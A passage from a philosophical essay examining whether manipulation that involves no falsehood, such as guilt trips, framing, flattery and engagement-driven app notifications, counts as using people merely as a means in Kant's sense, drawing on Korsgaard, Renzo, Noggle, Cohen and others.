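Korsgaard's broader principle seems to forbid a lot that hardly anyone objects to. A host who plays music to help his guests relax, a job applicant who smiles at her interviewer, and a man who tells a joke before asking a friend for a ride are all relying on something besides reasons.

One reply is that the principle is about controlling people, not merely affecting them. The host's music doesn't determine what his guests will do. But the fundraiser doesn't control his listener in this strong sense either, so a principle narrow enough to permit the music may also permit the guilt trip.

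Korsgaard's remarks about jokes suggest another reply. She says that telling a false story as a joke isn't wrong, because jokes are meant to amuse and would still do so if everyone told them. Lies usually work only because most people are truthful. Charm is like joking in this respect, since it still works when everyone practices it. But some kinds of manipulation do too. Patients would presumably find "survive" more comforting than "die" even if every surgeon said "survive".

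Korsgaard could also accept that charm is wrong from an ideal point of view but permissible in practice. She says something like this about lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. But she introduces the idea to explain how good people may deal with evil, and a dinner party doesn't call for special principles. It seems better to count more things as appeals to reason, such as the applicant's smile, which gives the interviewer some evidence of what she would be like to work with. This broader account still doesn't cover the music, because it gives the guests no reason for anything.

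The consent tests can also be too strict about concealment. In one example, some young men lost on a mountain late in the day follow an experienced hiker down, staying out of sight because they are embarrassed to need him. He doesn't know he is guiding them, so they have prevented him from choosing whether to help. On Korsgaard's test, they seem to use him merely as a means, though they do him no obvious wrong. Lina Papadaki suggests adding a condition that the person must have a right to make the choice he is denied. The hiker may have no right to decide whether people walk behind him. On the amended test, we can't condemn the app just because its user doesn't know about the timing. We also need to know whether she has a right to choose whether a company uses her loneliness to bring her back, and we can't settle that by asking whether she could consent.

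### Whether duties matter more than consent

Some philosophers conclude that an account of using people merely as means shouldn't start with consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a duty-based definition, on which X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y as a means and in doing so violates a duty to Y. Consent still matters for many duties. If a woman lets her neighbor borrow her car, he no longer has a duty to leave it alone. But other duties don't depend on consent, so whether someone consented can't settle every case.

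Someone who sits in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of his eyes uses her without her consent, but he has no duty to ask. A person can also consent and still be wronged. Kahn points out that servile people may agree to let others use them as mere means. The encyclopedia describes a poor mother who agrees to become a rich man's personal slave if he pays for her children to attend excellent schools. She understands the offer, and he hasn't threatened her, but many people would say he uses her merely as a means.

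Kleingeld can answer the case of the mother. Anyone who becomes a slave master adopts the principle of using another person whether or not that person continues to consent, and this already violates Kleingeld's second condition. She also holds that humiliation and contempt are wrong without being forms of mere use, so she can condemn much of what people do to the servile without changing her account. The case of the shadow is harder for Kleingeld, because the man uses the stranger without making this conditional on her consent.

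The duty-based definition handles these examples well, but it explains less. It implies that the fundraiser uses his listener merely as a means if he owes her a duty not to play on excessive guilt, but it doesn't settle whether he owes her that duty. If there is such a duty, consent could sometimes waive it, as when a smoker asks her friends in advance to make her feel guilty about every cigarette. But the listener's inability to refuse can't ground the duty, because she was able to refuse all along.

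## The view that manipulation turns a person's own agency into a tool

Because the fundraiser's listener could have said no, several philosophers look to what he did with her thinking to explain how he might have wronged her. They hold that we should reason with people, and that someone who operates another person's mind like a piece of equipment fails to do this, even if she sees what he is doing and could stop him.

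### Reasons as levers

Thomas Hill finds this idea in Kant's discussion of the duty to respect others. In *Humanity as an End in Itself* (1980), he takes Kant to hold that we should try to reason with people "rather than to manipulate them by nonrational techniques". This view counts against a surgeon who relies on the soothing sound of "survive", since the sound of a word is no reason to have an operation. It is harder to apply to the fundraiser, because the child really is hungry and so he does give his listener a reason.

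Claudia Mills's *Politics and Manipulation* (1995) deals better with speakers like him. A manipulator, she writes, "is interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason may suit him as well as a good one. Suppose the fundraiser describes the child only because his records show that her story brings in the most money. What he says is true and relevant, but he is using it as a causal lever. Mills also thinks that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, but her point about levers doesn't depend on disguise.

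A Kantian has to explain what is wrong with operating a person. Wanting to find what works can't be the whole problem. A doctor whose patient keeps skipping his insulin may try three explanations until one gets through, and nobody would object if all three gave the patient good reasons to take it. Saying that manipulators treat people like machines isn't enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks this comparison is part of the concept of manipulation but denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts it as manipulation when someone uses nonrational influence to quiet another person's insecurities so that the two can get along.

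In *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation* (2014), Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that subverts rational choice. If "manipulation" meant "wrongful influence", as "murder" means wrongful homicide, telling the surgeon that her choice of words was wrong because it was manipulative would not explain why it was wrong. "Subverts" is hardly neutral, but Wood objects only to definitions that build in the judgment that the influence is wrong. A definition may still name a feature, such as damage to a person's reasoning, that we have separate reasons to dislike.

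### Why "bypassing reason" fails as a definition

People usually deliberate before they give in to a guilt trip or flattery. The fundraiser's listener thinks about the child, what she herself has failed to do and how much she can spare before she decides. The speaker whose colleague has just praised his talk considers her request before he takes her shift. So although people often say that manipulation bypasses reason, these forms of it usually don't in the literal sense. A subliminal "Drink Coke" message would, if such messages worked as well as people imagine, because it would produce behavior without any input from deliberation. Eric Cave has described a related kind of influence that engages motives the target is not conscious of having, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

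In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers the timing of the app's notification but not the fundraiser's appeal, because his listener can hardly fail to notice that he is making her feel guilty.

On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reason whenever it is nonrational. This covers guilt and flattery, but it also covers a graphic film about texting while driving that gives viewers no new information, and a parent's request that a bully imagine being bullied. Few people would call the film or the request manipulation. We could count appeals to emotion as rational, but then we would need to know which of them are manipulative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that is close to the question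 the definition was supposed to answer.

*An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the main attempts to define manipulation and suggests that no definition may capture it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation is influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition can cover guilt trips that don't bypass deliberation, but it leaves open what respecting the capacity requires. Jason Hanna is more specific about at least some types of manipulation, which he says use nonrational means that make the target deliberate worse. The film about texting does not make drivers deliberate worse, because it reminds them of a danger they tend to forget.

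### Renzo's argument

In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), Massimo Renzo uses a similar idea to explain why manipulation breaks Kant's ban. He says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, says that on Kantian grounds manipulation is wrong partly because it deprives people of agency. Renzo thinks that manipulated people keep their agency, and that the manipulator needs them to keep it. Renzo's earlier work on war gives the example of a government that wants a war for financial or strategic advantage and presents it as necessary to neutralize some danger. The government relies on its citizens to recognize that a real danger would be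 a good reason to fight, so it couldn't use them this way if they were unable to respond to reasons.

That government deceives its citizens, but Renzo's argument doesn't require deception. We can set it out like this:

1. Kant's formula protects a person's rational agency, which includes her capacity to respond to reasons.
2. A manipulator intentionally makes this capacity work badly, so that she will do what he wants.
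3. He doesn't disable the capacity, because his plan needs her to deliberate and decide.
4. He therefore uses her rational agency as a means to his own end.
5. Someone who uses a person's rational agency by making it work badly does not also treat it as an end.
6. Therefore, he uses her humanity merely as a means.

Renzo says that the manipulator co-opts our practical agency so that it is "turned against itself", and step 5 explains why this matters. Without that step, the argument would imply that honest advisers act wrongly, since they too need their clients to deliberate and decide. Step 5 seems right, because treating someone's judgment as an end should at least rule out spoiling it to get something from her.

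The argument also explains what the false promise has in common with manipulation that involves no falsehood. The borrower gets his money because the lender judges the loan reasonable, and he spoils that judgment with a lie. The fundraiser spoils his listener's judgment with guilt. If Renzo is right, the lie was only the borrower's method, and a person can do the same wrong without lying.

But Renzo's argument doesn't explain everything Kant's formula forbids. A robber's threat gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over her wallet, and she responds well to that reason. Subliminal messages, if they worked, would bypass their target's reasoning. In both cases, the victim's lack of any say better explains the wrong.

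Nagging may be an exception too. A mother whose son nags her for a phone may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth buying him one, in which case he hasn't made her reason badly. But Robert Noggle argues in a 2025 book that manipulative pressure works by getting people to choose against their better judgment. If the mother does this, Renzo's account covers her case.

A case Joel Rudinow described in 1978 shows how much Renzo's argument depends on the target's reasoning going wrong. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks a psychiatrist to admit him. She isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to grant the officer's request. The malingerer's plan depends on both of them thinking and deciding, but only the officer reasons badly as a result. Many people would say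 he manipulated the psychiatrist too. Renzo's argument doesn't explain what he did wrong to her, because she understood her situation perfectly.

Renzo's other 2025 paper, *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, criticizes Gibert's claim that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Renzo has a reason to reject that claim because he argues in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* that the wrong lies in what the manipulator does to the target's agency.

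### The fundraiser and the app

The child's hunger gives the fundraiser's listener a reason to donate. Suppose it is reason enough to give $20, but she feels so guilty that she gives $100 she needs for rent. She then fails to do what she has most reason to do. If she instead gives exactly $20, but only to get rid of the guilt, she does the right thing for the wrong reason, like the congregation whose preacher tricks them into feeding the poor. Kant's complaint about the preacher concerns moral motives, whereas Renzo's account covers reasons of every kind, so it also applies to a patient who chooses surgery because she likes the sound of "survive", even if surgery is her best option.

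On Renzo's definition, the fundraiser manipulates his listener only if he also intends her to fall short. Some people sincerely believe that ignoring a hungry child is almost as bad as taking her food, and a fundraiser has an incentive to believe it. If he does believe it, he is trying to show his listener how bad her inaction is, so he doesn't manipulate her, even if he is mistaken.

The app's designers could better defend themselves by saying that their user most welcomes news from her friends at eleven, when she is lonely, and that the timing helps her act on a reason she already has. This would be a good defense if opening the app gave her the company she wanted. But suppose the designers know that she usually scrolls for an hour and goes to bed lonelier. They are then relying on her to overestimate what the app will do for her. Looking for company when she is lonely is sensible, and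 they exploit that response to bring her back to the app.

But if the software found the hour by trial and error, perhaps nobody intended any of this. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. Renzo's definition is open to this objection because it requires intentional interference. Marcia Baron proposes a weaker requirement, that the manipulator aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how. The designers may well meet this requirement.

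Still, recklessness doesn't satisfy step 2 of the argument, because reckless designers would be just as pleased if people came back for good reasons. To show that these designers use people merely as means, a defender of Renzo would have to say that using someone's agency without caring whether you damage it fails to treat it as an end. This is plausible, since Kant's formula tells us always to treat people as ends, which presumably takes some care.

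Kantians have a further objection to everyday influences such as advertising that appeals to irrational impulses. Besides using people merely as means, such advertising may encourage them to let their inclinations govern them. Kant called this heteronomy and contrasted it with autonomy, in which the will follows a law it gives itself. The objection is stronger against some advertisements than others. Some make breaking moral rules look attractive, but a shampoo commercial with a waterfall in it seems unlikely to weaken anyone's commitment to morality.

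### Manipulating people for their own good

Renzo argues that the manipulator uses his target for his own end, but this seems not to cover manipulation that benefits the target. For example, when Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he is helping her do what she has already resolved to do.

Renzo replies that such a manipulator does make the other person's happiness his end, but doesn't treat her as "a rational agent free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how". The manipulator still imposes on her the end of achieving her goal. Irving wants Tonya to keep her resolution, and he has arranged for her to keep it whether or not she decides, on reflection, that she should.

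This also undermines the defense that a surgeon who wants only her patient's recovery isn't using him. On Renzo's view, she uses the patient's deliberation to bring about an outcome she has chosen for him, and her good intentions don't change that. Sunstein also offers a welfarist objection, that manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their situation. That objection is much weaker when the outsider is a surgeon and the question is medical, but Renzo's doesn't depend on who knows more.

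His reply is less convincing if Tonya asked for help. Suppose she told Irving last month, "If I start talking about going back, do whatever it takes to stop me." Irving is then pursuing an end she gave him, by a method she accepted in advance. He still interferes with her reasoning tonight, but he doesn't seem to impose anything on her. Renzo could say that tonight's Tonya must also be free to change her mind. Otherwise he has to admit that consent sometimes determines whether steering someone is wrong, though he never mentions consent in his argument.

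### Which reasons count

On Renzo's account, the manipulator keeps his target from responding adequately to her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that philosophers use "reason" in many senses, so we can't evaluate accounts of this kind until we know which sense each one uses.

The choice between accounts of reasons can reverse the verdict. An egoist who doesn't care about hungry children might give $20 because a fundraiser made him feel guilty. If everyone has moral reasons to help, whatever they care about, the guilt led him to do something he had reason to do, and at worst he did it for the wrong reason. If his reasons depend on what he cares about, he had no reason to donate. The surgeon's case is similar. Sher and McKenzie suggest that listeners can take hints from a speaker's wording, and whether a patient swayed by the word "survive" reasons badly depends on whether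 taking such a hint from a doctor counts as responding to reasons.

A speaker can also use arguments that she doesn't accept herself. An atheist who wants her devout brother to visit a sick neighbor might quote scripture to him. Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy would forbid this, because she doesn't accept the reasons she appeals to. But if her brother's reasons depend on his own beliefs, she is helping him respond to those reasons.

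Judging people only by the reasons we think they have would be risky. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller wrote a book about sales and advertising practices they consider manipulative. Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, because in her view they inferred manipulation from choices they found irrational. Anyone who applies Renzo's account can make the same mistake. If a man spends his bonus on a motorcycle, a critic who thinks he should have saved it may conclude that the dealer manipulated him, when he simply wanted a motorcycle.

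A Kantian can avoid much of this by asking whether the target reasoned badly by standards that she would accept herself. Kant's formula protects people's capacity to set their own ends, even ends that others think are foolish. On this version, the fundraiser manipulates his listener if he deliberately makes her guilt influence her more than she would allow on calm reflection. Kant similarly remarks that a popular orator's judgments lose their weight when his listeners reflect. But it is hard to find out what the listener would allow. A woman who gave $100 and regrets it the next morning may have recovered her judgment, or she may just feel less generous than she did the day before.

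### Room for emotion

Anyone who thinks that feelings belong in good decisions will have trouble relying on Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his picture of rational agency appears to be highly intellectual. If respecting people means respecting only that kind of agency, unemotional argument might be the only acceptable way to influence someone, and a woman who cried while asking her brother to stop drinking would be doing something wrong.

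But Kant himself recommended lively examples, and Renzo doesn't object to feelings as such. His test is whether an influence makes someone respond worse to her reasons, and feelings often help people respond better. The sister's tears show her brother how much his drinking hurts her. That is a reason to stop, and he may have understood it only in the abstract before. Someone who felt no fear on an icy road would probably drive worse.

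Renzo's account also handles the host who plays music to relax his guests better than Korsgaard's principle does. The host doesn't need to give them a reason for anything, because relaxed guests can judge the conversation and the wine at least as well as nervous ones. A restaurant that chose its music to make diners lose track of their spending would be different.

The fundraiser's case is harder, because we can't say that he makes his listener feel too guilty unless we know how guilty she should feel. Noggle's test of whether an emotion suits the situation doesn't settle this. Someone who thinks that affluent people do serious wrong by ignoring hunger will find a great deal of guilt suitable, while someone who thinks that giving is generous but optional will find hardly any suitable. They can agree about everything the fundraiser said and did, and even about Renzo's argument, and still disagree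 about whether the fundraiser manipulated her.

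## The view that manipulation always contains a hidden deception

If the fundraiser had also deceived his listener, nobody would need to settle how guilty she should feel. Some philosophers think that every manipulator deceives his target about something, even when all he says is true. If they are right, Kant's argument about the false promise already covers manipulation, and a Kantian doesn't need to extend it. Lemos made a similar argument about Kant's orator, finding a lying promise in his performance.

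For this to work in general, the false belief has to help the manipulator get his way. The lender hands over his money because he expects to get it back. If the listener wrongly thinks the fundraiser is a volunteer, but would have given as much to a paid employee, her mistake doesn't explain how he got her money.

### Where the false belief might be

For Claudia Mills, the hidden deception lies in the reasons the manipulator offers, which he knows are bad but disguises as good. A salesman does this if he tells a family they should buy a boat because their neighbors have one, even if the neighbors do have one.

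Her account fits the fundraiser fairly well. The child's hunger is a good reason to give, but he presents it as being as strong as a thief's reason to return what he stole. A listener who accepts this has a false belief about how much she owes. But if she gives only to stop feeling guilty, she need not believe anything false about what she owes. The other three cases fit worse. The surgeon's accurate odds are a good reason, and she doesn't offer the sound of the word "survive" as a reason. The colleague never suggests that giving a good talk obliges the speaker to take her shift, and the app only reports that some friends have posted photos.

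Radim Belohrad looks instead at the manipulator's intentions, which he thinks always differ from the ones she projects. His account fits the colleague's compliment best, since the speaker may be charmed only because he takes her praise as spontaneous. It may also fit the surgeon, who seems only to be informing her patient but is also steering him. But the fundraiser's listener knows that he wants her money, and the app's user probably has no view about why the notification came at eleven.

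The political theorist Gregory Whitfield sometimes requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny her intentions. The colleague could certainly say she was just being nice. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle objects that this leaves open who has to find the denial plausible, and how plausible it has to be. He also points out that people have reason to hide their plans to do almost anything others would object to, including stealing a car. Secrecy helps a car thief, but it isn't what makes car theft wrong. Similarly, the colleague may have hidden her motive because she was already doing something the speaker would mind.

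Manipulation might also work through misleading associations. When Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive, he had in mind various ways of making things seem other than they are. Critics of advertising similarly object to cigarette advertisements that link smoking with a vigorous cowboy. The app might work this way if its user comes to associate it with company, although it usually leaves her lonelier. The surgeon's wording associates the operation with living, and the fundraiser's story associates keeping one's money with taking a child's food. The colleague's praise, by contrast, only leads the speaker to associate her with pleasure she really gave him.

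But an association need not be a belief. A smoker can know that cigarettes won't make him healthy and still like the picture of the cowboy. Likewise, the patient can know that 10% of patients die and still feel better hearing that 90% survive. If the association influences people who believe nothing false, it doesn't deceive them.

### Manipulation in the open

Some manipulators seem to hide nothing. They are a problem even for a defender who combines these proposals, each of which fits some of the cases, and says that every manipulator deceives his target in one way or another. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a mother who dislikes her daughter's trivial decision about her private life and asks how her daughter could do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees what her mother is doing, and gives in.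 Dunstan's *Manipulation and Influence* (2023) gives the example of Megan, who flirts with a shop assistant while her boyfriend Darcy watches, and winks at him. Darcy knows that she is only trying to make him jealous, but he feels jealous anyway. Children who nag for ice cream and teenagers who press a friend to smoke are just as open about what they want.

Sincere charm is a less certain counterexample. Suppose a woman is especially warm to her brother-in-law before she asks him to fix her roof. She really is fond of him, and he knows about the roof. She hasn't deceived him, but it isn't obvious that she has manipulated him either. The guilt trip and the peer pressure are stronger counterexamples, because hardly anyone doubts that they are manipulative.

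Belohrad accepts that people sometimes see through a manipulator, but he says what matters is whether she could be explicit about her intentions. Cohen answers that a mother has to act hurt to make her daughter feel guilty, and that her acting can work even on a daughter who understands it. If she merely announced that she could act hurt, she wouldn't be manipulating anyone. He adds that explicitness doesn't always spoil the effect, since placebo pills can help patients whose doctors have told them what the pills are. The parallel is weak because the pills don't steer anyone's decision. But the mother could say, "Yes, I'm trying to make you feel guilty, and you should," and her daughter might well give in.

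Belohrad's other reply is that open influence is coercion when people can't resist it. Cohen gives the example of drug companies that choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know what the representatives want, and the companies presumably keep sending them because the visits increase sales. But nobody would say that a representative coerces a doctor by being pleasant to him. Recognizing what someone is trying to do also usually gives a person more control over how she responds, so it would be odd if that recognition turned manipulation into coercion.

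### False beliefs without deception

Even when a manipulator hides her motives, she may not be deceiving anyone. Cohen imagines that Nicole's neighbor Isaac, once a proud carpenter, has felt worthless since his stroke. Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she asks Isaac to build it because she wants to restore his confidence. He thinks she came because she needed his help. Cohen denies that she deceived him, because people don't owe their neighbors an account of their motives, and a general duty to give one would destroy privacy.

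On the traditional definition, Nicole did deceive Isaac, since she meant him to have a false belief. But the example is a problem for Belohrad whether or not we call it deception. If Nicole did nothing wrong, then leaving someone with a false belief about one's motives isn't enough to wrong him, and the colleague must have done something more. Perhaps she used the speaker's pleasure in her praise to get out of a shift, in which case his false belief about her motive is at most part of why she wronged him.

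Cohen's earlier paper, *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), defends a narrower definition of deception. A deceiver must communicate a falsehood, if only by a gesture or an implication, and the target must believe it because the deceiver communicated it. Cohen thinks that deceivers give a person's judgment bad information, while manipulators interfere with how that judgment works. His main example is a company that makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which are otherwise identical. The company intended this, but Cohen says that it didn't deceive them, because coloring a pill doesn't communicate a claim. Kant's packed suitcase is different, since people understand packing to mean that someone is about to leave.

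Cohen treats framing the same way. One shop owner tells customers about a 3% surcharge for credit cards, while another nearby describes the same difference as a discount for cash. The second owner expects most people to conclude wrongly that his shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that if the second owner deceives people, so does the first, because both signs give the same information. This argument isn't very persuasive, since only the second owner chose his words to produce a mistake. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to Cohen, argues that cases like these are even more common than he suggests, so how we classify them matters a good deal.

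For Kant's ban, however, the company that sells blue pills is close to the false promiser whether or not we say that it deceives people. Its customers pay because of a false belief that it intended them to have, and they can't agree to a purchase on those terms any more than the lender could agree to the theft of his money. Cohen's distinction is more useful for cases in which nobody ends up with a false belief. A patient who knows both the survival rate and the death rate has accurate information. If the surgeon wrongs him by saying "survive", she does so by affecting what he makes of that information.

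### Faulty emotions and faulty attention

On a more flexible view, manipulators trick people, but not always into false beliefs. Noggle's 1996 test for excessive guilt was part of such a proposal, which covers beliefs, desires, emotions and attention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, sets out the standards Noggle had in mind. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, and desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do. Emotions should make what matters most in the situation stand out. Attention goes wrong when someone dwells on what matters less to her choice. On this view, a manipulator tries to move a person away from these standards.

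Noggle's proposal covers all four cases if the details are right. The fundraiser makes his listener feel too guilty, and the colleague makes the speaker feel more obliging than a compliment warrants. The surgeon draws her patient's attention to a comforting word when he should be thinking about the odds. The app encourages its user to want to do something she may think she has little reason to do. The account also covers Darcy, who has no false belief about Megan's flirting but feels jealousy that doesn't suit the situation.

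Anne Barnhill largely accepts this approach but adds that the manipulated person must fall short of the standards in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against that person's self-interest. Under this condition, a coach who makes a nervous player a little overconfident before a match might not count as manipulating the player. But a Kantian has reason to leave the condition out, because the borrower wrongs the lender even if the lender ends up better off.

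On Noggle's broader account, deception is one kind of trickery, and inducing excessive guilt is another. Because this account explains manipulation without requiring a false belief in every case, it undermines the claim that we needn't extend Kant's argument. It also gives Kantians some reason to extend the argument. If the borrower treats the lender merely as a means because he makes the lender's thinking go wrong for his own purposes, the fundraiser seems to do the same to his listener.

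Unlike the lender, a listener who feels too guilty may still be able to consent, so grouping the two cases together doesn't show that they are wrong for the same reason. To conclude that they are, a Kantian has to hold, as Renzo does, that damage to a person's reasoning matters even when she knows all the facts.

Noggle's proposal also needs a standard for when an emotion is excessive. In 1996 he doubted that there were objective standards for emotions, and he thought that a manipulator often couldn't know the target's own standards. He concluded that the influencer's own standards are the ones that count. Manipulation then resembles lying, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false. Werner objects with the example of Egon, who thinks that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves him best. When Egon frightens or flatters people into serving him, he is moving them toward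 what he considers their ideal state, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating them.

This result is especially awkward for a Kantian, because Egon treats other people as tools more thoroughly than almost anyone. Werner finds it unclear whether Noggle counts an influencer's view of what is ideal for someone only if he has made some effort to identify with her. Such a requirement might exclude Egon, but it would still clear a fundraiser who has honestly tried to see his listener's side and thinks she should feel terrible. Werner argues that no such requirement can make the account both plausible and definite enough while the account ignores whether the influencer's beliefs are valid.

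### Pressure and weakness of will

A trickery account also has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, because a person can give in to them without an unsuitable emotion or a false belief. Noggle tries to solve this problem with a newer account in his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, where he argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes. Someone who falls for a trick ends up with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while someone who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgment, a mistake philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

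Some manipulation seems to lead people into mistakes without deceiving them. Suppose a man who is trying to drink less takes another beer because his friends won't stop teasing him, even though he still thinks he should refuse. His friends haven't tricked him, but he has made a mistake by his own standards. Michael Cholbi's idea that resisting temptation wears people down may explain why such pressure works. When a child asks for ice cream for the twentieth time, he gives his father no new reason to agree, but by then his father may be too tired to do what he thinks best.

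The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people. An example of Barnhill's, which Cohen retells, suggests why it might not. Two parents have agreed to decide about family trips between themselves, and one of them wants to go camping. While they are discussing it, he asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. She isn't weak-willed, because she does what she thinks best, and she has no false belief or unsuitable emotion.

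Noggle could say that her husband manipulated her situation and not her mind. In his work on politics, he compares the first kind of manipulation to a trap, which closes off options, and the second to a trick, which gets someone to choose badly among the options she has. Rudinow's malingerer does both, since he tricks the police and traps the clinic's admitting officer. The distinction seems reasonable, but it means that neither deception nor mistakes can explain everything that people call manipulation. The husband wronged her by taking away a choice that they had agreed to make together.

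Whether or not Noggle is right about pressure, his account doesn't support the claim that manipulation always contains a deception. A man whose friends pressure him into drinking against his better judgment knows what he is doing and what they are doing to him.

### Whether deception is wrong because it manipulates

Some Kantians think deception is wrong for the same reason as manipulation, so they don't look for a hidden deception to explain why manipulation is wrong. Tamar Schapiro calls this the "deception-as-interference" model. Wilson, in *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, attributes versions of it to Korsgaard and others. Wilson explains that the model places the central wrong in subverting or controlling another person's agency, and a lie is simply a very effective way to do that.

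If this is right, the case for extending Kant's argument is much easier to make. As on Renzo's view, the falsehood was only the borrower's method, and anyone who takes over another person's decision by other means commits the same wrong. Wilson thinks the model presumably also forbids exploiting a person's fears or passions to get her to do what one wants. The fundraiser could no longer defend himself by saying that his story was true. He would have to argue that his listener's guilt left her in charge of her decision.

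But the standard model would then apply just as strictly to manipulation. According to Wilson, deceiving someone for her own good is as wrong under the model as deceiving her for gain, because only the form of the act matters. He describes Mary, who has recently left an abusive partner and asks a friend whether her ex would take her back. The friend knows that he would, and that Mary will take silence as a yes. Under the standard model, the friend may not lie unless Mary has lost the capacity to decide for herself. Few people would accept that, by the same reasoning, Irving would do just as much wrong by manipulating Tonya into staying away from her abuser as by manipulating her for his own profit.

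Wilson also thinks the model pays too little attention to carelessness. A job candidate might send a rival to the wrong address on purpose, or he might give a stranger bad directions to her interview because he can't be bothered to think. The rival and the stranger could both miss their interviews, but the candidate is trying to control only the rival. Wilson bases his own account on what Kant calls inner freedom, a person's capacity to govern herself by reason when her desires pull the other way. Respecting this capacity in others means not manipulating them, and also taking care not to mislead them or rush them into decisions. He considers deliberate manipulation worse than carelessness but wrong on the same general grounds. His account permits lying to Mary only as a last resort and as part of a wider effort to help her. The app's designers are also open to criticism on his account if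 they never asked how their software was bringing people back.

But dishonesty may be a wrong of its own. In another of Cohen's examples, a man named Smith is waiting to cross a street when a passerby asks whether it leads to the market. Smith knows that it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks this is deception without manipulation, because Smith isn't working on the man's psychology or giving him a part in any plan. A defender of the interference model could reply that Smith did influence what the man would do next. Still, the most obvious thing wrong with Smith's answer is that it was a lie. He only wanted to be left alone, so it would be strange to say that he used the man merely as a means.

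If dishonesty is a separate wrong, the borrower may have wronged the lender twice, by lying to him and by using him merely as a means. The fundraiser didn't lie, so comparing him to the borrower can show that he did wrong only if he too used someone merely as a means. Using someone in this way can't be the same as dishonesty, because Kant's robber does it and need not lie.

Cohen thinks that deception is normally worse than manipulation. The duty not to deceive forbids communicating falsehoods. He holds that a duty not to manipulate would require people to make sure that others judge well, which is a duty to help and so weaker, if it exists at all. He also denies that manipulation is inherently wrong, even in one respect, because ordinary life is full of harmless examples, such as smiling to put someone at ease or waiting for a good moment to ask a favor. But the fundraiser deliberately made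 his listener judge worse, which is more than failing to help her judge well. A duty not to do that requires him only to refrain, just as the duty not to lie does.

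## The view that manipulation without falsehood is not use merely as a means

Even if the fundraiser has a duty not to impair his listener's judgment, he might break it without using her merely as a means. Some philosophers think manipulation leaves a person's agency intact. Others think that when a manipulative act is wrong, something besides the manipulation makes it wrong, or that "merely as a means" describes an attitude few manipulators have. If any of them is right, comparing the guilt trip to the false promise isn't enough to condemn the guilt trip.

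### A person who still chooses

In an influential 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". A manipulator doesn't take away his target's choice, and he usually relies on her making one. Buss also thinks that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her most notable example is courtship, which often involves much manipulation and may require it. A man who waits a day before calling a woman so that he won't seem too eager is trying to influence her feelings, and she might be sorry if everyone stopped doing such things.

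Buss is right that manipulated people make choices. But the lender in Kant's false-promise example also chooses to lend, and Kant holds that he is used merely as a means. So the fact that someone chose doesn't show that she wasn't used merely as a means. We also need to know whether she chose under fair conditions.

"Autonomy" also has several meanings. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes agential autonomy, which a person has when her behavior is a genuine action of hers, from rational autonomy, which she has when she acts on what she believes are the weightiest reasons. She has personal autonomy when the values she cherishes most determine what she does. Manipulation nearly always leaves agential autonomy intact. But the man whose friends tease him into another beer against his better judgment isn't rationally autonomous at that moment, and the app's user lacks personal autonomy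 if she scrolls for an hour that she would much rather have spent practicing the piano.

The fundraiser's listener is a harder case because, if guilt convinces her that she has most reason to give away $100 of her rent money, she is acting on what she believes are the weightiest reasons. One could still argue that the fundraiser undermined her autonomy, since faulty beliefs and emotions make people worse at achieving ends they have chosen for themselves. That argument would apply to the listener if she then can't pay her rent.

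Courtship shows that people can welcome influence that gives them no reasons, which counts against Korsgaard's principle that we may control people only by appealing to their reason. In *Ethical Seduction*, Tillman argues that seduction is neither good nor bad in itself, and that engaging someone's latent desires indirectly can be part of what makes it good. But people who want to be wooed seldom want to be made to feel bad about themselves so that a date will seem like a relief. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* defends a stricter view than Tillman's, that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperate circumstances.

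So an autonomous person might accept some of the four influences and reject others. A frightened patient may be glad that his surgeon chose a comforting word, but it is hard to imagine the app's user being glad that a company profits from her loneliness. And if Kleingeld is right that we need people's actual consent to use them in a particular way, liking charm in general is not consenting to this colleague's compliment.

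### Whether manipulation adds anything to the wrong

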